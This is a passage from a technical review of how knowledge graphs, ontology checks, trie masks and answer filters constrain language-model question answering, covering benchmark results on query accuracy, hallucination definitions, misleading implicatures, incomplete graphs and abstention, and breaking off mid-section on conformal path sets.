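*A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) tested how well GPT-4 writes database queries, using 43 questions about insurance data, such as the average time taken to settle a claim. GPT-4 wrote each query from a single prompt, and the researchers scored the result the database returned. When GPT-4 wrote in SQL, the usual language for tables, 16.7% of the results were right. When the same data appeared as a knowledge graph and GPT-4 wrote in SPARQL, 54.2% were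 right. On questions that needed more than four tables, none of the SQL results were right, compared with 35% to 39% of the results from the graph.

The SQL prompt contained only the table definitions, while the SPARQL prompt contained an ontology that described the business concepts and how they relate. The result therefore does not show that graphs are inherently easier to query, and a fuller description of the tables might have closed some of the gap. Almost half of the graph answers were still wrong, even though a real database had run each query as written.

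### Checking the query against an ontology

Software can use an ontology's rules to catch some bad queries. On the Velorin graph, a rule might require interacts_with to join two drugs. A query for everything that interacts with gout would break the rule, because gout is a disease. Allemang and Sequeda (2024), in *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering*, added such a check to the insurance test. When a query broke a rule, software sent the model an explanation, and the model rewrote the query. After three failed repairs, the system returned "unknown". It answered 72.55% of questions correctly, returned "unknown" for 8% and gave wrong answers to 19.44%.

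This check is a gate, since a query that keeps failing never produces an answer. *CYGNET* (2026) describes a similar gate for Cypher, another graph query language. It checks each query against the graph's schema before it reaches the production database, and also flags queries that would use a lot of computing resources. In tests on 98 broken queries with five Google models, it repaired between 80.6% and 95.9% within three attempts. *Symbolic Separation* (2026) describes a system for sensor data that can ask the user to clarify a request. If it cannot produce a working query within a set number of attempts, it ends in a "Failed" state.

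A query can pass all these checks and still ask the wrong question. If the model writes (Velorin, treats, x) when asked about interactions, the query obeys every rule and returns gout. Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026), in *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, illustrate this with three queries about Dublin:

| Question | What the query asks for | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| When was Dublin founded? | Dublin's date of birth | Flagged correctly, because the ontology says that a city cannot have one |
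| What is the population of Dublin? | Dublin's population | Flagged wrongly, because the ontology does not declare "population" |
| Who founded Dublin? | People born in Dublin | Passed wrongly, because the query breaks no rule |

Orzechowski and colleagues then measured how often each outcome occurs with recent models. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered 210 questions about the protein database UniProt three times each. Of the 4,410 answers, 3,383 contained a query that software could check. The ontology that UniProt's experts publish flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers, but also 16.8% of the correct ones. Its flags were right only 1.6 percentage points more often than random flags, a difference that could be due to chance.

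Many false alarms arose because the published ontology did not match the data. For example, it declares one property's values as decimals, although all 139 are whole numbers. Most of the false alarms that two annotators examined involved terms that the ontology did not declare. An ontology derived from the data flagged only 3.5% of the correct answers, but also only 8.2% of the wrong ones.

Better rules would not have caught most of the errors. The annotators found that the wrong answers that had passed came mainly from queries that took the wrong path through the graph or applied the wrong filter. The researchers also changed the meaning of 245 correct queries while keeping them valid, for example by replacing a minimum with a maximum. Checks against the published ontology and the one derived from the data caught none of these. A language model given both the question and the query caught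 all 41 that it judged. On the models' real answers, though, acting on such a judge's flags spoiled more answers than it fixed.

The insurance and UniProt results may both hold in their own settings. The insurance ontology came with rules that map the database to it, which leaves less room for the database and ontology to disagree. GPT-4 in 2023 was also wrong much more often, so there were more errors for a check to catch. In the UniProt test, almost all wrong answers came from queries that returned plausible results. As models get better at writing valid queries, a larger share of the remaining errors is likely to be about meaning, which an ontology check does not detect.

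The guarantee can also be lost after the query has run. *SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics runs for public databases. The system checks each query against the schema, typically gets a working one within three corrections, and runs it. A language model then explains the result to the user. The paper states that the check cannot guarantee the query's meaning. The explanation is also unrestricted text, so a model that received "Tasmide, Brenil" from a database could add Orlex. The user can rely on the database's answer only if the system also shows the original result.

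### Checking an answer after the model has written it

Software can also compare the model's claims with the graph after the model has finished its answer. Zhu and Mandivarapu (2024) describe an early version in *Trustful LLMs*, built at Microsoft for an assistant that answers questions about the company's products. Software extracts triples from the answer and from the retrieved documents. If the subject of a claim does not appear in the documents' triples, the software deletes the claim and the sentence containing it. Otherwise it keeps the claim or replaces the part that does not match.

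With Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, the repair removed 18% of the entities in the answers and raised the average score for how well they matched their sources from 3.72 to 5.00 out of 5, as rated by GPT-4. Deletion makes an answer more faithful to its sources but can also remove true statements. For example, the procedure would delete a correct claim about Corvane from an answer about Velorin if the documents never mentioned Corvane.

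A rule of this kind is more like a mask than like retrieval, although it acts later. If software rejects every answer that contains an unsupported claim, no such answer can reach the user, whatever the model's probabilities. The weak point is extraction, because a program that checks prose must first find the claims and match their names to the graph, whereas a mask on a path works on exact tokens. Zhu and Mandivarapu match names by similarity, so "M365 Business Basic" counts as "Microsoft 365 Business Basic". With a loose enough threshold, the same method could match Velorine to Velorin.

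*KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) replaces the fixed rule with a trained classifier. It is applied to systems that answer a question by choosing entities from a retrieved part of a graph. The classifier is a neural network that passes information along the graph's links. Its input marks the entities in the question and those the answering model has chosen, and includes an extra node that represents the question. For each chosen entity, the classifier estimates the probability that the choice is wrong. Software then sends the names of the flagged entities to the answering model and asks it to revise its answer, up to five times.

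In the main experiments, the answering model could already return only entities from the retrieved part of the graph, or reply "unknown". On the Velorin graph, this would rule out Orlex but permit gout. In the test data, 46.2% of the replies on WebQSP were marked as wrong entities, as were 55.1% on CWQ and 62.9% on PUGG, a set of questions in Polish. Zhang and colleagues found errors in the WebQSP and CWQ answer keys, so some of these replies may have been right. But the results still show that a list of permitted entities does little to help the model choose the one that answers the question.

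Sawczyn and colleagues report detecting wrong answers with F1 scores of 82.0 on WebQSP, 87.4 on CWQ and 84.3 on PUGG. The CWQ and PUGG scores are less impressive than they look, since flagging every answer as wrong would score 83.5 on both. It would score 65.9 on WebQSP, where wrong answers were less common.

The revised answers give a better idea of what the method is worth:

| Benchmark | F1 before revision | F1 after revision |
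|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 59.5 | 72.5 |
| CWQ | 57.2 | 71.7 |
| PUGG | 53.1 | 67.2 |

These gains are large, and most of the improvement came in the first round. Part of it may come from just asking again. In the UniProt test by Orzechowski and colleagues, a plain request to re-check fixed 20.2% of the wrong answers that the published ontology had flagged, while a message that explained the problem fixed 28.3%.

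KG-Guard does not guarantee a correct answer, because its classifier can miss an error and the model can respond to a flag with another wrong answer. It can also let a flagged answer through, because the process stops after five rounds even if the classifier still flags the answer, which happened for a substantial share of the questions. If the right entity is missing from the retrieved part of the graph, asking the model again cannot recover it. The best available reply is then "unknown", which KG-Guard does not check.

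### The designs compared

The table includes a trie mask, as used in GCR, for comparison.

| Design | What enforces the limit | What the limit covers | When the graph has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only the retrieved facts | The model's tendency to follow its prompt | No part of the output with certainty | The model may decline or guess |
| Trie mask | Software that blocks tokens | The stated path | The model has no path to write, or must write one that does not answer the question, unless the trie includes a way to decline |
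| KARLA | Software that inserts a value from the graph | Each value that the model looks up | The model writes a value from parametric knowledge after a failure token |
| Query result returned as the answer | Database software that runs the query | The whole result, but not whether the query fits the question | The result is empty, or a count is too low |
| Ontology check that ends in "unknown" | Software that blocks invalid queries | The form of the query | A valid query still runs and may return nothing |
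| Repair of extracted triples | Software that deletes or replaces claims | The claims that the software manages to extract | The software deletes the claim |
| KG-Guard | A trained classifier, and the model's response to its flags | Entities given as answers, without a guarantee | The model may reply "unknown" or keep a wrong answer |

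## What a valid graph path does not guarantee

Of the designs just compared, a trie mask gives the firmest guarantee about the path a model writes. But a user who relies on the resulting answer needs four things to be true:

- The string is in the allowed set.
- The path it describes exists in the graph.
- The path bears on the question.
- The conclusion follows from the path.

Masking ensures that every finished string is in the allowed set. The path then exists in the graph if the software put only real paths into that set, that is, if

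A ⊆ Paths(G)

where A is the allowed set and Paths(G) contains every path in the graph G.

This condition can fail. The trie in *NaviGATE*, for example, holds entity names instead of paths. A trie of paths can also go out of date. Luo and colleagues suggest caching the tries for frequent questions. If a curator then deleted a wrong triple, a model using the cached trie could still output the triple until the software rebuilt the trie.

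Masking does not ensure that the path bears on the question or supports the conclusion. For the question "Which drugs interact with Velorin?", GCR's trie would permit all three of these paths:

| Path | Conclusion drawn from it | Path exists | Bears on the question | Conclusion follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velorin → treats → gout | Velorin treats gout | Yes | No | Yes |
| Velorin → interacts_with → Tasmide → belongs_to → class K | Velorin interacts with Corvane, another class K drug | Yes | Yes | No |
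| Velorin → interacts_with → Tasmide | Velorin interacts with Tasmide | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The conclusion about Corvane happens to be true, but the path does not establish it, because drugs in the same class can have different interactions.

### Real paths and unsupported answers

Luo and colleagues report a WebQSP question about which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represents. The listed answer is South Brisbane. GCR wrote a path from Bligh to a record of a government position she held, then to the position's jurisdiction, Queensland, and answered "Queensland". The path exists in the graph but does not identify her electoral district. Another question was who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street*. The graph lacked the name of the actor, William Roache, and GCR answered "Ken Barlow".

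They present a question about the historian Niall Ferguson's wife as a success. Without the constraint, the model invented a path to the wrong woman. With it, GCR wrote

Niall Ferguson → children → Thomas Ferguson → parents → Ayaan Hirsi Ali

and answered "Ayaan Hirsi Ali", which matches the benchmark. The path bears on the question, because many people are married to the other parent of their child. It does not establish a marriage, though, and would look the same if the parents had divorced or never married. If the graph lists both parents, an equally valid path leads from Ferguson back to himself.

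Freebase can represent marriage more directly. In an example from *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026), one relation leads from Vladimir Lenin to a marriage record, and another leads from the record to Nadezhda Krupskaya. This path also has two hops, so if the graph had a marriage record for Ferguson, GCR's trie would include the equivalent path.

GCR's training may explain why its model took the path through the child. Luo and colleagues trained it on all the shortest paths from the question's entity to the answer. For a married couple with a child, the path through the marriage record and the path through the child are the same length. Unless a shorter path exists, the model learns from both as equally good reasons. The 2,826 WebQSP training questions produced 28,307 examples, about ten per question, although some of the extra examples come from questions with several answers.

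*Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem. In its example, the question is which film with a character named Woodson starred Tupac. One path reaches *Gridlock'd* through acting relations and another through music recordings. A model trained on both learns that a recording can be evidence that someone starred in a film. Yao and colleagues therefore use a language model to pick out the sensible paths before training.

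Even the acting path, as printed, does not name Woodson, so it checks only part of the question. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) tests how such omissions affect a model's answers. GPT-4o-mini could answer every question in the test when its prompt contained all the relevant triples. It could not answer them all when the prompt contained only the shortest paths to the right answer, because those paths often left out necessary information.

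### When a conclusion follows

Two paths can have the same shape but support different kinds of conclusion. In *Reward on Path* (2026), a model asked for Demeter's siblings wrote a path to her parents and on to their children: Hera, Poseidon, Hestia, Hades and Zeus. The paper calls this path spurious, and the benchmark lists only Zeus. But anyone who shares a parent with Demeter is at least her half-sibling, so the path does support the conclusion once software excludes Demeter herself. The Ferguson path goes through a shared child, which does not imply marriage.

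Luo and colleagues' illustration of a reasoning path has the same gap. In it, Alice is married to Bob, and Bob is Charlie's father. They write that Alice "could be reasoned to be the mother" of Charlie, but she could also be his stepmother.

One remedy is to write down rules for combining relations. Jwa and colleagues give the example that the father of one's sibling is one's own father, although even this fails for half-siblings who share only a mother. On CLUTRR, a set of invented family stories, answers derived from such rules were right 99.2% of the time. But the benchmark's answer key comes from the same rules, and about 47% of the questions also allow a reading involving step-relatives or in-laws. The score therefore shows that the software applied the rules correctly, but doesn't establish that the people were related in that way.

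WebQSP has no such rules, so Jwa and colleagues' software predicts a chain of relations from similar training questions. Of the predicted chains it could follow to an answer, 79.3% matched the annotated meaning of the question. The rest, about a fifth, were valid paths in the graph but did not match what the annotators took the question to mean.

The evidence for GCR is weaker. Luo and colleagues had a language model rate the logical coherence of GCR's paths from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.9. On their scale, a 4 means mostly coherent, with minor assumptions or weak steps. They take the result as evidence of coherence, but an average does not show how many paths were as weak as the one for Ferguson.

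### What "zero hallucination" covers

Luo and colleagues define zero hallucination to mean only that the generated paths exist in the graph. They say this ensures the reasoning matches real-world facts, but they accept in their discussion of limitations that missing and incorrect facts can cause "occasional false positives".

The definition does not cover the draft and final answers, which GCR generates without the mask. The path to Queensland therefore meets the definition, even though the answer based on it is wrong.

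GCR's reported rate of 100% faithful reasoning covers only correctly answered questions, so it excludes the Bligh question. The Ferguson question counts as a full success because the measure does not test whether the path supports the answer. A more exact claim would be that GCR produces no invented paths.

### From a string to a claim

Philosophers distinguish the content of a sentence from what a speaker does with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* finds this distinction in both Gottlob Frege and C. S. Peirce. Peirce observed that a single proposition may be "affirmed, denied, judged, doubted" or put as a question without becoming a different proposition. The same applies to the content of a triple:

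- Velorin interacts with Tasmide.
- It is a myth that Velorin interacts with Tasmide.
- Velorin might interact with Tasmide.
- If Velorin interacts with Tasmide, the leaflet should mention it.

Only the first sentence asserts the interaction outright. The second denies it, the third hedges, and the fourth leaves open whether it occurs. A mask that covers only the triple does not distinguish between these uses. In DoG, for example, the model writes freely between triples, so it could write a triple from the graph and then a sentence denying it.

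On one standard account, a speaker who asserts something commits to defending it against reasonable challenges or withdrawing it, and allows listeners to assert whatever follows from it. Words such as "probably" weaken that commitment. The Velorin triples record no degree of confidence, so how strongly a reply asserts one depends on the surrounding words.

Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can make such a commitment. *AI assertion* argues that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that treating a chatbot as a proxy for someone else leaves a gap in responsibility for what it says.

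A reader may act on the reply whether or not software can assert anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses a comparison with airport announcements: if an announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, why not when a computer does? Passengers will probably go to the gate in either case, and a doctor may similarly rely on a reply about Velorin.

### True statements that mislead

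Suppose the reply to "Which drugs interact with Velorin?" is "Velorin interacts with Tasmide and Brenil". Everything in the reply is faithful and correct, but a reader could easily conclude that Corvane is safe to take with Velorin.

This conclusion is an implicature, something a speaker suggests without stating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives H. P. Grice's explanation that people generally assume a speaker is cooperating, and so is being truthful, relevant and as informative as the conversation requires. "Some athletes smoke" therefore usually suggests that not all do. Similarly, a list of interacting drugs suggests that there are no others.

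Sometimes the suggestion is weaker. Someone who replies that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" suggests only that they do not know the town. The list of drugs could likewise mean "these are the ones I know of", which is all the graph supports. *Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) states the usual open-world assumption that every triple in the graph is true but some true facts may be missing. But a reader who believes the system contains every known interaction will probably take the list as complete.

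What the list suggests also depends on the question. If the user had asked for two examples of drugs that interact with Velorin, the same sentence would not suggest that there were no others. Checking the sentence against the graph cannot reveal this difference, because the sentence and the graph are the same in both cases. There is also no reliable procedure for working out implicatures. The encyclopedia notes that Grice's reasoning, applied mechanically, also predicts many implicatures that speakers never intend.

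A speaker can cancel a misleading implicature by adding a qualification, such as "Other drugs may also interact with Velorin". No triple in the graph expresses this, so a mask that permitted only graph paths would block the qualification unless the designer added it to the allowed set.

### Answers built only from templates

A supporter of strict constraints could reply that software should write the whole answer by inserting entities from the graph into a fixed template, such as "The graph records interactions between [drug] and [list]. Other interactions may exist." Because a person wrote the wording in advance, the model cannot add Orlex, deny a triple or leave out the warning. For a service that only looks up drug interactions, this is probably better than letting a model write the answer.

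However, templates do not settle which claims a path supports. A template that turned every path linking two people through their child into a statement that they are married would be wrong for every unmarried couple. A literal template would say that Niall Ferguson and Ayaan Hirsi Ali are the parents of Thomas Ferguson, which is faithful to the path but does not answer the question.

Jwa and colleagues' results give an idea of how many questions such a system could answer. Their software can return entities directly from the graph, without a language model writing the answer. The WebQSP and CWQ figures come from questions they set aside for a final test.

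| Benchmark | Origin of the questions | Questions answered (%) | Correct among those answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaQA | Templates about films | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| PathQuestion | Templates about people | 77.0 | 96.2 |
| WebQSP | Written by people | 17.6 | 89.8 |
| CWQ | Written by people | 4.9 | 95.9 |

On WebQSP and CWQ, the software answered only when it found exactly one entity. This rule would exclude the question about Velorin, for which the graph lists two drugs. Without the rule, the software could answer 45.6% of the main WebQSP test questions, but only 78.7% of those answers were right. It could answer 11.8% of those from CWQ, with only 52.0% right.

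Some of the lost coverage is due to this method. Jwa and colleagues cite other systems that turn questions into queries and reach an F1 of up to 78.8 on WebQSP, compared with 64.4 for their own derived answers. A system that wrote better queries would make template answers more widely useful.

Templates would not make the answers richer. If Velorin interacts with Tasmide only in patients with kidney disease, a template cannot include that restriction unless the graph stores it. Explaining why Corvane's drug class is a reason for caution would need another template, and so would comparing Velorin with a different gout drug for someone who already takes several medicines. Designers can add templates for the needs they foresee, but users will ask for explanations and comparisons that nobody planned for.

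A system could instead show a template sentence for each recorded fact and put the model's commentary in a separate, labelled passage. The commentary might still name Orlex, but the user could see that the name did not come from the graph. The template sentences need careful labels too. Jwa and colleagues recommend describing an answer that passes their checks as derived under the predicted relations rather than as a "verified answer".

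## How restriction affects accuracy when the graph is complete and when it is not

A mask can guarantee that an output path exists in the graph, but the answer can still be wrong. Whether masking improves accuracy depends mainly on whether the correct answer is in the allowed set.

### The expected-accuracy theorem

Nguyen and colleagues compare masked and unmasked answers with the same prompt x and the same reasoning R, which the model has already written. Let Y\* be the correct answer, made up of T tokens. Without a mask, a randomly drawn answer is correct with probability P(Y\* | x, R). With a mask, the probability is

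P_C(Y\* | x, R) = P(Y\* | x, R) / (Z₁\* × Z₂\* × … × Z_T\*)

if Y\* is in the allowed set, and zero if it is not. Z_t\* is the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens after it has written the first t − 1 tokens of the correct answer. Each Z is above zero and no greater than one, so dividing by them cannot make the result smaller. The result is strictly larger if, somewhere along the correct answer, the mask blocks a token that the model could have written.

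Greedy decoding is safe for a similar reason. If the correct token was already the most probable at every step, it still is after the mask removes some of the other tokens.

In the first Velorin example, the model gives 0.40 to Tasmide, 0.20 to Brenil, 0.15 to Corvane and 0.10 to Orlex after "Velorin → interacts_with". Suppose that it chooses interacts_with with probability 0.6 and treats with probability 0.3, that it gives gout 0.9 after treats, and that every path stops after one triple. For the path to Tasmide, Z is 0.9 at the relation and 0.6 at the drug, so the path's probability rises from 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 to 0.24 / (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.44.

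| Path from Velorin | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| interacts_with → Tasmide | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| interacts_with → Brenil | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| interacts_with → Corvane | 0.09 | 0 |
| interacts_with → Orlex | 0.06 | 0 |
| treats → gout | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Anything else | 0.22 | 0 |

Corvane interacts with Velorin, but the graph lacks the triple for this interaction. If Corvane is the only correct answer to a question, a masked system cannot answer correctly. If the question asks for all the interacting drugs, the system can find at most two of the three. The mask also makes the wrong path to gout more likely, because it raises the probability of every permitted path.

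The theorem covers a mask on the answer, whereas GCR masks the path that comes before the answer and leaves the answer unconstrained. Nguyen and colleagues call this a reasoning constraint. They show that it helps if it admits only reasoning that leads to the correct answer, and that it prevents a correct answer if it excludes all such reasoning and the correct answer too. A trie of graph paths usually contains a few useful paths among many irrelevant ones, and the theorem does not cover that case.

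### Tests with the same prompt

Experiments that keep the prompt fixed mostly agree with the theorem. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks, a model joins the last letters of four names, and a second model reads its reasoning and writes the answer. A mask that allowed only four letters, in the required format, raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for all six Qwen models in the comparison. Constraints on reasoning helped less consistently. Forcing a model to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on maths problems, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a set of competition problems by 6.6%.

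Xu and Bouyarmane ran a similar comparison on tasks where the model picks from a long fixed list. The correct choice is always on the list, so the theorem's condition holds by design. Masked decoding had the highest accuracy in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Without the trie, the models named a listed option at least 95% of the time in only eight of the 24 combinations.

*GraphRAFT* (2025) used an actual graph to test a system that writes database queries under a mask that keeps them consistent with the graph. Removing the mask lowered the system's scores only slightly when it had been trained on all the available data. The scores fell more when it had been trained on a tenth of the data, including a 16% drop in the share of right answers found among the top 20 results. A model with no training for the task could not answer any question on its own, but with the mask it came close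 to several of the comparison systems.

This pattern fits the formula. The Z values are small for an untrained model, so the mask removes a lot, but training teaches the model to avoid invalid names by itself.

### Whether constraints harm reasoning

Several studies have found that models reason less well when they must answer in a format such as JSON. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated any effect of requesting the format in the prompt from any effect of also enforcing it with a mask. They gave six open-weight models maths, science and logic problems, and compared free text with four output formats.

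Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect appeared with the request alone, and in the other three it appeared only under masking. Most of the harm therefore came from asking the model to reason and format at the same time.

In tests by Lee and colleagues, adding the mask to the format request lowered the scores of five of the six models by 1.4 to 3.2 points, averaged over several versions of the prompt. Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt requested a format, but one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on maths when a mask forced it to write XML. These results do not contradict the theorem, which holds the reasoning fixed. The models had to reason inside the required format, so the mask changed their reasoning.

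The losses in accuracy can be severe in very small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on simple synthetic problems. A strict schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. One model, SmolLM2, became more accurate because it had often failed to produce usable JSON without the schema.

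Ray's calendar test is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 requests into calendar entries, and every entry was valid both with and without the mask. But the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors under the mask were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A mask that accepted everything the model wrote freely would have had very little to block. Perhaps this mask also fixed details that a validity check ignores, such as spacing or the order of the fields, and so made the model write text it would not otherwise have written.

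A common remedy is to apply the mask late. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the model reasons freely until it produces the token that normally ends a reply. The mask then starts, and the model writes its final answer in the required form. On a set of school maths problems, Llama 3 8B scored 48.9% when the mask covered everything, 66.2% in free text and 77.9% with the late mask. Much of the gain over free text came from the way answers were extracted, since the same free text scored 74.7% when a larger model extracted the answers.

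All of these studies except *GraphRAFT* test formats, fixed lists or simple patterns such as "four letters", and no study of reasoning among them tests facts from a graph. The difference matters because a trie built from a graph excludes every answer that is missing from the graph or that the search failed to find, whereas a JSON schema with an open text field excludes none. The advice to let the model reason first may still apply. DoG partly follows it by letting the model write freely between triples, while GCR's path-writer starts on the path immediately.

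### What a missing triple means

A train timetable is normally complete, so if it lists no train at 9:15, there isn't one. Database designers call this the closed-world assumption, meaning that anything absent is false. Most knowledge graphs need the open-world assumption, under which a missing triple leaves the fact unknown, as it does for Corvane and Orlex.

A mask on answers in effect applies the closed-world assumption, under which anything missing from the graph is false. It gives both drugs a probability of zero, even if its designers know that the graph has gaps.

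The condition in the theorem can fail often. Sawczyn and colleagues found that the part of the graph their search returned contained at least one listed answer for 63.0% of questions in WebQSP, 47.7% in PUGG and 39.9% in CWQ. A model restricted to the entities in that part could not have given a listed answer to the remaining questions. CWQ's answers came from Freebase, so the missing answers on that benchmark are probably due more to the search than to gaps in the graph.

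When Li and colleagues tested DoG, they avoided this problem by removing every question whose answer was not in the graph they supplied. They kept 1,542 questions from WebQSP and 2,617 from CWQ. If they began with the usual test sets of 1,628 and 3,531, they removed about 5% and 26%. They wanted to measure reasoning over the graph and had noticed that models fell back on their internal knowledge when the graph lacked the answer. DoG lets a model do this because the final answer is free text.

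Because of this choice, the gains of 0.5 to 3.4 points from DoG's mask come from questions for which the theorem's condition roughly holds. It does not hold exactly because Li and colleagues filtered by matching names and, as they point out, an answer can appear in the graph without any relevant path leading to it.

### Deleting triples on purpose

Researchers can study incomplete graphs by deleting triples and asking the same questions again. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,050 questions and 13 systems, removing up to 30% of the triples supplied for each question. They chose which triples to remove in several ways. In the table, "near the question" means triples that touch an entity in the question but not an answer, such as the triple about gout on the Velorin graph. "Near the answer" means triples that touch an answer or lie one hop from it, with the closest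 removed first. The last three columns show how many points of F1 each system lost, so a negative number is a gain.

| System | F1, all triples | Random | Near the question | Near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReaRev (trained network) | 80.8 | 4.5 | −1.2 | 11.9 |
| NSM (trained network) | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | 12.1 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 19.8 |
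| Qwen2.5 7B, triples in prompt | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, triples in prompt | 84.4 | 6.1 | −0.5 | 15.8 |

All 13 systems lost the most when the missing triples were near the answer, with drops of 10.3 to 21.3 points. Losing triples near the question often made little difference, and NSM improved greatly, probably because it had less irrelevant material to process. Part of this contrast may come from the procedure, because Wang and colleagues removed fewer than 30% when a question had few triples of the chosen type.

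For the four models that simply read the triples, the effect of deleting triples near the answer also depended on the size of the graph. Scores fell by an average of 26.7 points when the question came with a small graph and 7.4 points when it came with a large one, which is more likely to contain a second path to the answer. The drop was about twice as large for questions with several answers as for those with one.

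Generate-on-Graph tries to fill gaps in the graph by having the model write missing triples from its parametric knowledge. It still lost more accuracy here than the two other systems that search the graph step by step, although all three used the same 7B model. A model this small may not know enough to supply the missing triples.

El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, fill gaps from patterns in the graph instead. Their system, XoG, first estimates which relations an entity ought to have:

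ψ(r | e) = F[t, r] / Σ_k F[t, k]

where t is the type of entity e, and F[t, r] counts how often entities of that type occur with relation r. If many drugs have an interacts_with triple, XoG will consider that relation for a drug that has none. A second component represents entities and relations as lists of numbers and ranks the entities most likely to complete the triple. A language model then selects from the ranked list.

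El Khatib and Difallah tested XoG by deleting between 20% and 80% of the triples on the path from the question to its answer, along with any other relation between the same two entities. They report that XoG consistently beat comparable methods that had no training on question answering. In their tests without a graph, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 76.0% of WebQSP and 54.1% of CWQ correctly, while the newer GPT-5.5 reached 79.1% and 74.0%. A strict mask prevents a model from giving such answers when a triple is missing, so on questions about well-known facts, the accuracy lost to masking has grown as models have improved.

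A predicted triple could also go into a trie. The allowed set might then include Corvane, which shares a class with Tasmide, but it might also include Orlex. The mask would no longer guarantee that every path exists in the recorded graph. Even a correct prediction may be impossible to trace to a source, so *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) measures separately whether a restored triple matches a deleted one and whether a passage of text supports it.

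None of the 13 systems in *MissDiag* masks tokens, and El Khatib and Difallah's comparison leaves out GCR and DoG. For a mask on the answer, though, simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let c be the share of questions whose answer is in the allowed set, g the accuracy that the mask adds on those questions, and b the accuracy of the unmasked model on the rest. The mask raises overall accuracy only if

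c × g > (1 − c) × b

If g is 0.034, the largest gain in Li and colleagues' tests, and the unmasked model gets 30% of the remaining questions right (b = 0.30), then c must be above about 0.90 for the mask to improve overall accuracy. With a smaller or more obscure graph, b might be close to zero, and the mask would almost always help.

This calculation treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" as equally bad. *MissDiag* does the same, because it keeps the listed answer fixed when it deletes the triples that support it. A system that abstained because of the missing triples would score zero, as would one that named Orlex. The experiment therefore measures how much accuracy a system loses, but not which systems abstain instead of giving a wrong answer.

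### Declining to answer

Even if the trie includes an abstention string, such as "no answer in the graph", the model may not output it. Suppose someone asks about interactions, and a failed search returns only the triple about gout. An unmasked model might give "gout" a probability of 0.01, the abstention string 0.001, and nearly all the rest to drug names. Masking removes the drug names and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.91 and 0.09. The outcome depends on the ratio between two very unlikely outputs, and ordinary training does little to make that ratio accurate.

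Sawczyn and colleagues' answering model, Llama 4 Scout, could reply "unknown" instead of naming an entity, so their data give some idea of how well this option works in practice.

| Benchmark | Replied "unknown" when the answer was absent | Replied "unknown" when the answer was present |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 39.1% | 3.6% |
| CWQ | 55.4% | 11.2% |
| PUGG | 39.6% | 1.0% |

The model declined far more often when the answer was absent, but it still named an entity in 45% to 61% of those cases. Every such reply was wrong by the benchmark's standard. On CWQ, this happened for about 27% of all questions. A newer model might do better, because some now decline readily in tests of factual recall, but those tests do not restrict the model to a list of plausible wrong answers.

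In graph-guided retrieval, abstention usually depends on an instruction in the prompt, and Han and colleagues' results on unanswerable questions showed that its success varies widely. When a lookup fails in KARLA, the model falls back on its parametric knowledge instead of abstaining.

Software can also make the decision before the model writes anything. In *PassiveQA* (2026), the system declines if the question is too vague, if the graph has no connection to it, or if the information needed to answer it is entirely absent. The model then only words the refusal, using the reason the software supplies. This is more dependable than an instruction when one of the rules applies, but a single missing triple might not trigger any of them. Velorin and Corvane are both in the graph, and a path joins them through Tasmide and class K, so software that looks for a connection would find one.

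Letting the model reason first may make abstention worse. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning models fail on unanswerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that these models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but often do not decline unsolvable ones. A designer who adds free reasoning to improve accuracy under a mask should therefore check that the model still picks the abstention string when it should.

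*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) takes a solvable puzzle, deletes one example so that the puzzle becomes unsolvable, and compares the model's replies to the two versions. A similar test could use a graph and delete the only triple that supports an answer. A good system would answer before the deletion and decline after it. The test needs both versions because a system that always declines would pass the second.

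### Path sets with a stated error rate

A system can return several paths, rather than one answer or none, and report how often such sets contain a correct answer. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold using questions with known answers.

Their software searches the graph and gives each retrieved path w a score V(w), with lower scores for more promising paths. For each calibration question q, it records

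S(q) = the lowest V(w) among retrieved paths that end at a correct answer

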